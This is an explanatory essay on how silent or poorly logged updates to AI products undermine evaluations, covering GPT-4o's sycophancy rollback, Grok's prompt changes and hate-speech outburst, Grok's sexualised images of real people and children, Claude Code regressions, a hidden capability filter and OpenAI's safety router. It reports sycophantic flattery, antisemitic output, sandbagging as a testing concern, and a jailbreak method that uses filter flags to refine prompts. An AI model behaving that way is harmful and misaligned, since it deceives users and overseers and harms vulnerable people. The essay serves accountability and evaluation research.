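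A careful reader who had tested GPT-4o in ChatGPT in mid-April could learn from those three sentences that the results came from an earlier version, and that the style of the model's answers might have changed since. Even a vague entry is enough for the narrow purpose of dating a result.

The release note was nearly useless for deciding whether to test again. Readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the weights or only the instructions, or which tests the company had run. They also couldn't tell that user ratings had a new role in training. In hindsight, "more proactive" may have been a mild description of the eagerness that had bothered the testers, but nobody could have worked that out on the day. The words "subtle" and "improvements" were worse than uninformative because they gave people a reason not to check.

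In an August 2024 entry, OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how responses had changed, but that measuring and communicating this was "an ongoing area of research in itself". According to The Decoder, it has also described updating a model as an "artisanal, multi-person effort". These difficulties are a fair reason for not predicting every effect of an update, but they don't explain leaving out what the developer changed and which tests it ran, which it knows because it chose them.

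On 25 April, OpenAI could have published a changelog entry saying that GPT-4o had new weights, that training now rewarded answers users had rated highly, and that its launch tests didn't cover sycophancy. A clinic whose patients used ChatGPT could then have decided that earlier evaluations of how the model treats vulnerable people needed repeating. The clinic still wouldn't have learned from the entry that the model might praise patients for stopping their medication, because OpenAI hadn't measured anything like that.

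Users noticed the flattery without a changelog because it appeared in ordinary conversations. They would have been much slower to notice a change like the one in the Heron 2 example, where the model refused fewer requests about poisons, because hardly anyone asks about poisons.

The release notes have no entry for the system prompt change on Sunday night. The 29 April entry covers the rollback and the reason for it. It also links to the post-mortem of 2 May, so OpenAI must have edited the entry at least three days later, without marking the edit. The added link is helpful and harmless, but a journal that did the same would have made a stealth correction under Aquarius and colleagues' definition.

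### Several models called GPT-4o

The update definitely reached ChatGPT. Whether it reached developers is surprisingly hard to establish.

In August 2024 OpenAI introduced an API name, chatgpt-4o-latest, for whichever version of GPT-4o ChatGPT was using. If the alias worked as described, it should have switched to HH on 25 April and back again a few days later. Neowin reported on the 25th that the update was available only in ChatGPT and not yet through the API. The Decoder, writing about the rollback, described the alias as still pointing to the most recent ChatGPT model. Both reports could be true if the alias lagged by a few days. The API changelog is the natural place to check, but it has no entry for either the update or the rollback. It also has no entry for the previous update, on 27 March, which did reach chatgpt-4o-latest according to the Model Release Notes.

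A researcher who ran a safety test through chatgpt-4o-latest on 26 April 2025 therefore can't tell from these records which model they tested. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because OpenAI's documentation page for the alias, *ChatGPT-4o*, lists no dated snapshot, and the alias is now deprecated. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The plain API name gpt-4o pointed to a snapshot from August 2024, according to a post quoted in *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The April update therefore didn't affect developers who used that name. But anyone who tested "GPT-4o" this way, which was convenient for automated tests, was studying a version several updates older than the one in ChatGPT. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after its launch in May 2024. Its release notes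 up to 25 April contain six entries headed as updates or improvements, and don't indicate which were major.

OpenAI described the model it rolled back to only as an earlier version with more balanced behaviour. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was the late March version, known internally as GG, which OpenAI kept because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was also too flattering. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman complained on X had made the chatbot sycophantic.

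The effect on a published evaluation depended on when and how someone had run it. A test of ChatGPT from early April stopped applying on the 25th and, as far as the weights go, applied again after the rollback. A test from February applied to neither version. OpenAI's own results on malicious requests may have held throughout, since HH had passed the company's safety checks. But those results did not cover the behavior that had gone wrong, so a reader who took them as evidence that ChatGPT was safe in general would have been misled even with an accurate log.

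### The 2023 comparison of two GPT-4 versions

Outsiders had measured changes of this sort two years earlier. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This was possible because OpenAI offered both versions of each model as snapshots in its API, which it never did for chatgpt-4o-latest.

The best-known experiment in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested whether models could identify prime numbers. It used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, with prompts to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March 2023 to 51.1 percent in June. Its average response shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version skipped the reasoning and just answered. It called almost every number composite, which was right about half the time because half the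 numbers were composite. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent over the same period.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, objected that this didn't show GPT-4 getting worse. The first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. As they explain in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so the change in the model's usual guess showed up as a collapse in accuracy. In a later talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found changed behaviour but no evidence of lost capability, and noted that users might need slightly different prompts to bring the capability out.

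The revised study's even mix of numbers answers part of the objection, since a model that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent and the March version scored 84. But the critics' main point still holds, because the study can't show that the June version had lost the ability to do the reasoning. Most of the difference came from whether the model followed the instruction to reason step by step. Without that instruction, GPT-4 scored 59.6 percent in March and 51.0 in June, a much smaller drop.

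Many safety evaluations, though, test behaviour. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 had become less willing to answer sensitive questions, so a refusal rate measured in March would have been wrong for the June model, regardless of its capabilities. The distinction between behaviour and capability matters more for tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, where a low score might only mean that the old prompt no longer works.

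Ordinary randomness doesn't explain the shifts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found a single version disagreed with itself on 2.8 percent of repeated questions in one check and 7.0 percent in another. They also found that 67.6 percent of GPT-4's answers changed between March and June when it was asked to count happy numbers, a special class of numbers. Standard benchmarks can miss changes like this. The ChatLog project tracked ChatGPT on common benchmarks and mostly found shifts below 5 percent.

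The problem has continued since GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was deteriorating, but thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

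### OpenAI's promise and its later release notes

In the post-mortem, OpenAI admitted that its April release notes hadn't contained enough information and that it hadn't proactively announced the update because it expected a fairly subtle change. It promised to communicate proactively about updates to the models in ChatGPT, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates as it does for major launches. Near the end of the post, OpenAI makes a weaker promise, to "try to communicate" subtle changes if they can meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. Willison had found OpenAI's first account thin, but he was delighted with the post-mortem and hoped that proper release notes were finally coming.

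The first few weeks were encouraging. On 12 May OpenAI logged a small change to GPT-4o's system instructions that made the model more likely to use the image tool when asked for a picture. In June OpenAI listed known limitations of its voice and search updates, including that the voice model sometimes produced sounds resembling adverts or background music.

But on 6 June OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a version of another model, o4-mini, because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses, and the release notes have no entry for the deployment. Barely a month after the promise, OpenAI had apparently made a silent update that may have affected safety. Readers of the notes learned of it only because it went wrong, so they can't count similar updates that went well.

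The entry closest to what an evaluator needs is from 15 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer. OpenAI reported no increase in sycophancy compared with the previous personality, based on the same internal tests it had described in GPT-5's system card. This links the change to a published evaluation and indicates that the earlier sycophancy result still holds. However, OpenAI gave no scores. The entry also appears only in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, while the o4-mini rollback appears only in the separate Model Release Notes, so a reader would have had to follow both pages to see both entries.

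OpenAI has been slower to record changes to reasoning settings in the notes. On 10 January 2026 it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a problem at two of its levels, and accidentally reduced a third, Extended. It logged these changes on 4 February, when it restored Extended. For those 25 days, anyone testing the model at Extended got less reasoning than the same setting had given before. Testers can use the late entry to identify the affected results, but it doesn't give the size of the reduction.

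OpenAI has kept its promise to announce updates better than its promise to explain their limitations. In 2026 it published safety scores with some dated updates to GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol, but many entries are as brief as the one from April 2025. The entry for a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant is a single sentence about a better follow-up tone and fewer teaser phrases, such as "You'll never believe". When OpenAI updated the chat-latest alias on 24 June, it used the API changelog to recommend a different model for production use and promise regular updates, but didn't describe what had changed.

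## Changed system prompts: Grok in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

Readers of OpenAI's release notes have to trust the company's description of changes. A system prompt is plain text, so a developer can publish the prompt itself. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now part of SpaceX), started publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after someone changed the chatbot's instructions without permission. Less than two months later, Grok was publicly praising Hitler, and at least one of the instructions xAI blamed was missing from the published prompts.

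In the spring of 2026, three overlapping changes made Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, worse at programming, although the models' weights stayed the same.

### The unauthorised change of May 2025

Grok has its own account on the social network X, which xAI owned at the time. When people tag the account in a post, it replies publicly. On 14 May 2025, it began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a largely unsupported claim about attacks on farmers, to its answers to unrelated questions, such as why enterprise software is hard to replace.

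xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and whoever made it had got around the company's review process. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk’s xAI tries to explain Grok’s South African race relations freakout* reproduces the statement, in which xAI promised extra checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. xAI hoped this would "help strengthen your trust in Grok as a truth-seeking AI".

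xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Users could already get Grok to reveal its prompt by asking. Igor Babuschkin of xAI had written, in a post he later deleted, that the company left the prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. But a prompt that someone extracts on one day doesn't show when it changed, or what it was before.

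The May statement gave the time of the change almost to the minute but left out the text of the altered prompt. Around the same time, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok’s prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible. If xAI had published the altered prompt, outsiders could have asked Grok about the Holocaust under both that prompt and the normal one and compared the answers.

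A log that employees fill in by hand would have missed the May change, because someone who evades a review is unlikely to write an entry about it. The software would have to record each new prompt automatically, as Aquarius and colleagues want journals' systems to do.

### What outsiders learned from the published prompts

On 8 July Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune that Grok's answers had shifted to the right because xAI had changed its prompt the day before. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new prompt told Grok to assume "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and encouraged politically incorrect views if Grok could substantiate them. An update two months earlier had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In April, nobody outside OpenAI had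 been able to trace GPT-4o's flattery to its cause in this way.

Reporters at The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions through the API, adding the published system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes one of them, about whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" when given the 16 May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

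By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly on government and the economy. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) reports that about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Someone who read only the prompts would probably have predicted the shift to the right but not the one to the left.

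Unlike Chen and colleagues, who compared complete versions of GPT-4, the Times could change only the prompt. But its method recreates only the old instructions, not the rest of the old system. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and X users' requests also passed through software that xAI hadn't published. The results are good evidence that the prompts affected Grok's politics, but they can't show exactly what Grok would have told an X user in May.

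The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. An evaluator who tests Grok through the API without a system prompt, which is a natural way to test a model, may therefore learn little about how the Grok account on X behaves, even if both use the same weights.

### Sixteen hours in July

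At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated some of the software that prepares requests for the Grok account. The update accidentally restored instructions that xAI had retired. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation. xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and disabled the account's replies after the update had been live for 16 hours.

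xAI said it had looked for the cause by running *ablations*, tests that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part matters, according to an apology on the night of 11 July quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). It identified three instructions. The first told Grok to tell it like it is and not fear offending "people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. When a thread already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to produce more of it.

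In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about politically correct people and didn't find it. xAI was copying prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI had added another suspicious line to the public prompts, telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that the antisemitic posts came after this change, and The Decoder makes the same connection. Yet this line isn't among the three that xAI blamed. If xAI's account is right, people who consulted the public prompts found a plausible but wrong explanation, as Willison did at first with GPT-4o.

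xAI's account may be incomplete, since it didn't publish its experiments, and it did temporarily roll back the public prompt after the outburst. Musk had offered yet another explanation on 9 July, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". The public line, the retired lines and hostile users could all have contributed. Outsiders could have tested the possibilities if they had had the full text that Grok received on 8 July.

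Publishing prompts didn't prevent the July failure. A code update unintentionally restored the retired instructions, so nobody would have thought to announce them. A complete automatic log might not have prevented it either, because someone would have had to read the new lines late at night and recognise the danger. Two of the three lines sound like ordinary social media advice, and xAI itself needed experiments to find out what they did.

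An automatic log would still have been useful the next morning. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article appeared about nine hours into the faulty update and discussed only the published changes, because the public couldn't see any others. With the full prompt, readers would have known that Grok had received new instructions overnight and that a hate speech test from the previous afternoon might no longer apply.

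xAI handled two smaller problems much better a week later. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme. When they asked what it thought about something, it searched for the opinions of Musk or xAI. On 15 July the company described both problems publicly and pointed people to the prompt changes on GitHub. Willison (2025) found the exact edits, including a new line requiring responses to "stem from your independent analysis". Readers got the reason for the change along with the old and new text, so they could test the fix themselves. xAI didn't provide any figures on how well it worked.

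### Which version of Grok made the illegal images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children, and it posted many of the resulting images publicly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Articles 34 and 35 of the act require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, which the European Commission published in 2026, investigators will also examine whether X sent it a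 special risk report before deploying Grok features that critically affected the platform's risks. Such a report would work like a log entry sent to the regulator before a change. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports don't mention Grok. The investigation was still open in early December 2026.

Establishing which Grok was responsible is difficult, because people could make the images by tagging the account, using an "Edit image" button on X, or using the separate Grok app and website, and the limits on these routes changed at different times. On 9 January X restricted the account's image replies to paying subscribers, but everyone could still use the edit button and the app. On 14 January xAI announced that X users could no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, but verified users on X still could, as could people using the app or website. A researcher who tried the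 request in mid-January might have got a refusal or an illegal image, depending on the route and the type of account, so the name "Grok" wasn't a stable reference, in Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, even for a single day.

Vergnolle writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". If xAI removed them, Grok became less safe on a particular date, and any earlier tests of its image filters stopped applying then. If xAI never built them, a competent test would have found the problem much earlier, and the December surge may have happened only because a trend caught on. People had been using Grok to put women in bikinis since at least May 2025, which fits the possibility that the guardrails were never built.

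The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) concluded in June that Grok's image tool had launched without proper safeguards. The Commissioner also considered the later safeguards inadequate, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). The companies disputed the findings and said they had already removed illegal content and limited what users could do.

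A history of system prompts couldn't settle this, because an image tool's refusals also depend on its weights and filters. Investigators would need dated records of both the weights and the filters for each route, including any changes that applied only to some accounts.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is a program that lets Anthropic's models write and edit software on a developer's computer. The model works inside a *harness*, software that supplies the system prompt, stores the conversation, and carries out the model's requests to read files or run commands. In early March 2026, users began to complain that Claude Code was getting worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings. The weights did not change, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six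 Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out, and developers who used the models directly through the API were unaffected.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the decision in a message inside the program, so this wasn't a silent update for Claude Code users. They could switch back to high, but most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April and called the March change "the wrong tradeoff".

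The next change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Providers also cache recently used conversations so that continuing them takes less computation, but a conversation left idle drops out of the cache. To make restarting faster, Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices. The deletions also forced the system to reprocess more text, which probably explains why some people hit their usage limits sooner. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

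On 16 April, the day it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The new model tended to be wordy, so the prompt told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file) and 100 words in final responses, unless the task required more detail. The limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which linked the limit to a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April and says it harmed coding quality, but doesn't name the test or give the scores.

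### Why the faults looked like a general decline

Anthropic's dates give the following sequence:

| Dates in 2026 | Changes in effect |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower default effort |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower default effort; lost reasoning in resumed sessions |
| 7–9 April | Lost reasoning in resumed sessions |
| 10–15 April | None of the three |
| 16–19 April | Length limit |

Few users experienced the whole sequence. Someone who had set the effort to high and always started fresh sessions would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Someone who kept the default and returned to old sessions every day would have seen Claude Code get worse twice, improve twice, and then get worse again. When users compared their experiences online, all their complaints had in common was that Claude seemed less capable. Anthropic found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback and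 at first couldn't reproduce the problems.

Many of Anthropic's staff used internal versions of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and an unrelated experiment on the company's servers made the lost-reasoning bug harder to reproduce. A change in how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. The length limit passed testing because the original tests were too narrow.

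The tests missed resumed sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case but which were the normal way of working for at least one heavy user. Willison (2026), in a blog post that shares the title of Anthropic's, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimates that he spends more time in resumed sessions than in new ones. He had 11 waiting when he wrote the post and had closed dozens more the day before.

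Dated public entries would have helped people separate the faults. A user who knew about the 26 March change could have given Claude the same task in a new session and in one that had been idle for two hours. If only the resumed session went badly, the lower effort setting couldn't explain it. With the text of the length limit, anyone could have compared Claude Code's work with and without it, as Anthropic eventually did. This was especially important for people who switched to Opus 4.7 on 16 April, because they got a new model and a new instruction together and could easily have blamed the model.

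But the entry for 26 March would have described the change Anthropic thought it was shipping. It might have read "Old reasoning is now cleared once after an hour of inactivity", when the software was actually clearing it at every turn. Readers would have known when and where to look for a problem, but they would still have had to find the bug themselves. Stella Laurenzo did much of that work without a changelog, by analysing 6,852 Claude Code session files. According to InfoQ, Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation well, though the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in Laurenzo's audit. With dated entries, Laurenzo could have checked whether each shift began on the day of a known change.

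One commenter quoted by InfoQ objected to Anthropic changing the prompt after publishing benchmark results that used an older one, and asked it to "at least tell users when the system prompt has changed". Another user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. The user may have found different instructions, since Anthropic mentions other prompt changes in the same period. A published history of the prompt would quickly show whether that was the case.

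Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of evaluations for each model, to release risky changes gradually, and to have more staff use the public version. It also set up an account on X to explain product decisions, with the same updates on GitHub, but it didn't promise to publish each prompt change.

The measured harm was to coding quality, and Anthropic reported no safety tests of the three changes in its postmortem. The changes could in principle have affected safety, as claude.ai's system prompt does. A published test of how often Opus 4.6 refuses dangerous requests through the API would have remained valid throughout, but a February test of whether Claude Code deletes files without permission would have been less reliable in early April, when the model could lose track of why it had started a task.

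## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: a safety filter that users could not see

Less than seven weeks after explaining the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safety filter that made some answers worse. Anthropic had described the filter in the model's 319-page system card, but users had no way of knowing whether it had affected a particular answer. AI researchers protested, and the day after the launch Anthropic apologised and said it would make the filter visible.

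### Weaker answers to some requests

Anthropic built the filter to stop Fable 5 from helping others develop the most advanced ("frontier") language models. The system card originally gave examples of such requests, which covered pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many computers, and the design of AI chips. Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the original.

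When the filter detected such a request, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic limited how useful the answer could be. Anthropic could change the prompt before it reached the model, add a steering vector (a list of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction), or fine-tune a small number of weights. It expected the filter to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

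Fable 5's other new filters are visible to users. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the apps pass a flagged request to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user. The API normally blocks the request and returns the reason.

Some news coverage mixed up the two mechanisms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that someone using Fable 5 to build their own AI would get a less capable model. In the original passage, Anthropic stated that the hidden filter would not switch models. The difference matters to testers because a switch can leave another model's name in the records, which a weakened answer from Fable 5 would not do.

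### Disclosure in a document and notice in use

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch post listed the three areas covered by the visible filters and promised that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs", but did not mention the hidden filter. Someone who read only the post would reasonably have assumed that any answer without a notice came from Fable 5 at full capability. They would have had to read as far as page 13 of the system card to learn about the hidden filter.

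A changelog can describe what a system may do, but it does not notify users when the system does it. If Anthropic had kept one for Fable 5, a candid entry for 9 June would have contained roughly what was on page 13. Readers could have learned that some answers about AI development would fall short of the model's best, but not which ones. The filter was also not a silent update, because Fable 5 had it from the start and Anthropic had disclosed it.

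Anthropic's change after release was to make the filter visible, which it announced late on Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reproduces the statement, under which requests about frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week" and the API would return a reason for refusing them. Anthropic kept the restriction itself.

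On 11 June, Anthropic revised the system card and listed the changed sections in a log at the front. This was much better than DeepSeek's overwritten entry about V4 Pro. But the log doesn't reproduce the old passage, and neither the log nor the statement gives the time the hidden version stopped running. Someone who tested Fable 5 on chip design on 11 June can't tell from these records which version they tested.

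Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) of models running with the first version of the filter, saying it was "no longer relevant". The footnote is still relevant to anyone interpreting a test from 9 or 10 June.

There can't be many such tests. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the US government had restricted access to the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and later restored it. The restriction was separate from the hidden filter.

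### What a hidden limit does to an evaluation

A filter that affects 0.03 percent of traffic can still affect a much larger share of an evaluation, because evaluators don't send ordinary traffic. Anthropic's visible filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, yet the cybersecurity filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. A test of training infrastructure and chip design work could similarly have triggered the hidden filter on almost every task.

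Testers can measure a filter's effect when the filter is visible. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. On Terminal-Bench, a test of coding in a command-line environment, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent and fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9 percent of its attempts. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer filters, scored 88 percent. The difference of about 4 points is a rough measure of how much the filters lowered Fable 5's score.

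According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, outside evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score that tried to measure Fable 5 alone and a "practical" score that included refusals and fallbacks. They can't make that choice if the filter is hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester runs Fable 5 on 200 tasks about building training systems, and the filter affects 50 of them. The model solves 120 of the other 150 tasks, but only 10 of those 50. If the tester can see which tasks the filter affected, they can report a score of 80 percent for the unrestricted model and 65 percent for the product. If the filter is hidden, the tester has only the 65 percent score and will probably publish it as a measure of what the model can do.

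That error could matter for safety because governments and researchers want to know how much AI models can speed up AI research. An evaluation that triggered the hidden filter would have underestimated that speedup. Anthropic's own assessment of the risk used Mythos 5, so the filter did not undermine it. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* notes that independent evaluators couldn't test Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

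Hidden filters also complicate tests for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude describes how the model should behave. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that the constitution tells Claude to be open about any way it is failing to help and not to sandbag deceptively. A tester who got a suspiciously poor answer about training software from Fable 5 couldn't have told whether the model had broken this rule or Anthropic had weakened the answer from outside.

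Such interventions can also have side effects. In the card's section on model welfare, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the filter caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress. The launched version caused no increase in apparent distress compared with the unfiltered model. Outsiders couldn't check for other side effects because they couldn't tell when the filter was active.

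The hidden filter probably had little effect on ordinary safety results, such as how often Fable 5 refuses to help with poisons. Anthropic expected it to affect little besides the model's usefulness for developing frontier models, and nothing published since contradicts that.

### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) also quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, who feared that the filter would hinder AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The reversal didn't address these objections, because Anthropic still restricts the same kind of work.

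Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, had called the policy "appalling". After the reversal, he wrote in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have. He could now try Fable 5 on his own work and find out whether it was restricted.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that users can't report false alarms they don't know about. Anthropic's filters have often caught harmless requests, and user complaints have helped the company improve them. This hidden filter could also have expanded to more topics, and outsiders would have noticed at most that the model seemed worse. The post's writer and several friends who work on AI safety couldn't tell whether their research would trigger the filter, so they hesitated to use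 Fable 5 at all.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that this kind of doubt did more damage than the filter, because making people worry about 3 percent of their queries is far worse than openly downgrading 0.3 percent. Doubt affects evaluations in the same way. Once testers know that a developer sometimes weakens answers without notice, they have to consider that explanation for every surprisingly low score in the affected area, even though it will usually be wrong.

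Mowshowitz also defends Anthropic on one point, and notes that every AI company trains its models to avoid some outputs in ways that users can't see. But those inhibitions are in the weights, so they are present whenever anyone uses the model, including when evaluators test it. With a filter that activates only for certain requests, evaluators and users can get different configurations under the same name.

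### OpenAI's safety router

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT conversations to a different model from the one the user had picked. It had mentioned the plan in a blog post on 2 September, as a safeguard for people in "acute distress". On 27 September, users found that ChatGPT was redirecting messages to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI hadn't documented. lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that technical data from the app revealed the switch.

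Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day that OpenAI was testing a router that could move "sensitive and emotional topics" to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care (quoted in Willison, 2025). As The Decoder notes, this covers much more than acute distress. A reader of the 2 September post would have expected the router to switch models during a crisis, but not whenever a conversation became emotional.

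Turley added that the router works message by message and that ChatGPT "will tell you which model is active when asked". This is weak notice, because a user would have to keep asking, and each question is a new message that the router might send to a different model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* found that it wasn't clear when switches happened and that users couldn't turn them off.

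By October, a note saying "Used GPT-5" sometimes appeared under a rerouted answer, with a short explanation. A user quotes OpenAI's description of the note in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), a thread on the company's developer forum. With that note, someone testing how GPT-4o treats a distressed user could exclude GPT-5's answers. Before the note appeared, they might have attributed GPT-5's caution to GPT-4o. This was a serious risk because researchers had worried about GPT-4o's treatment of vulnerable people since the sycophancy episode.

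The router probably made ChatGPT safer in those conversations, and OpenAI had a good reason to introduce it quickly. But it weakened the evidence about GPT-4o, because earlier tests no longer described what distressed users would get in ChatGPT and new tests in the app did not measure GPT-4o alone.

### The case for keeping filter changes confidential

Anthropic said it restricted help with frontier models because it didn't want to speed up developers whose models might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. It later told Fortune that it also wanted to protect the lead the United States and its allies have in advanced chips and the software that runs them. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models, but the people it worried about most were the least likely to obey them.

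It hid the filter because people can probe a visible one. If users get a notice each time the filter catches them, someone who wants help with a forbidden task can change a few words, keep whatever gets through, and use software to repeat this thousands of times. The UK AI Security Institute has published a method called boundary-point jailbreaking that works this way, using the filter's flags to improve its prompts. When the filter only makes answers slightly worse, the attacker has to judge the quality of each answer, which is slow and expensive if the answer is a long piece of training software.

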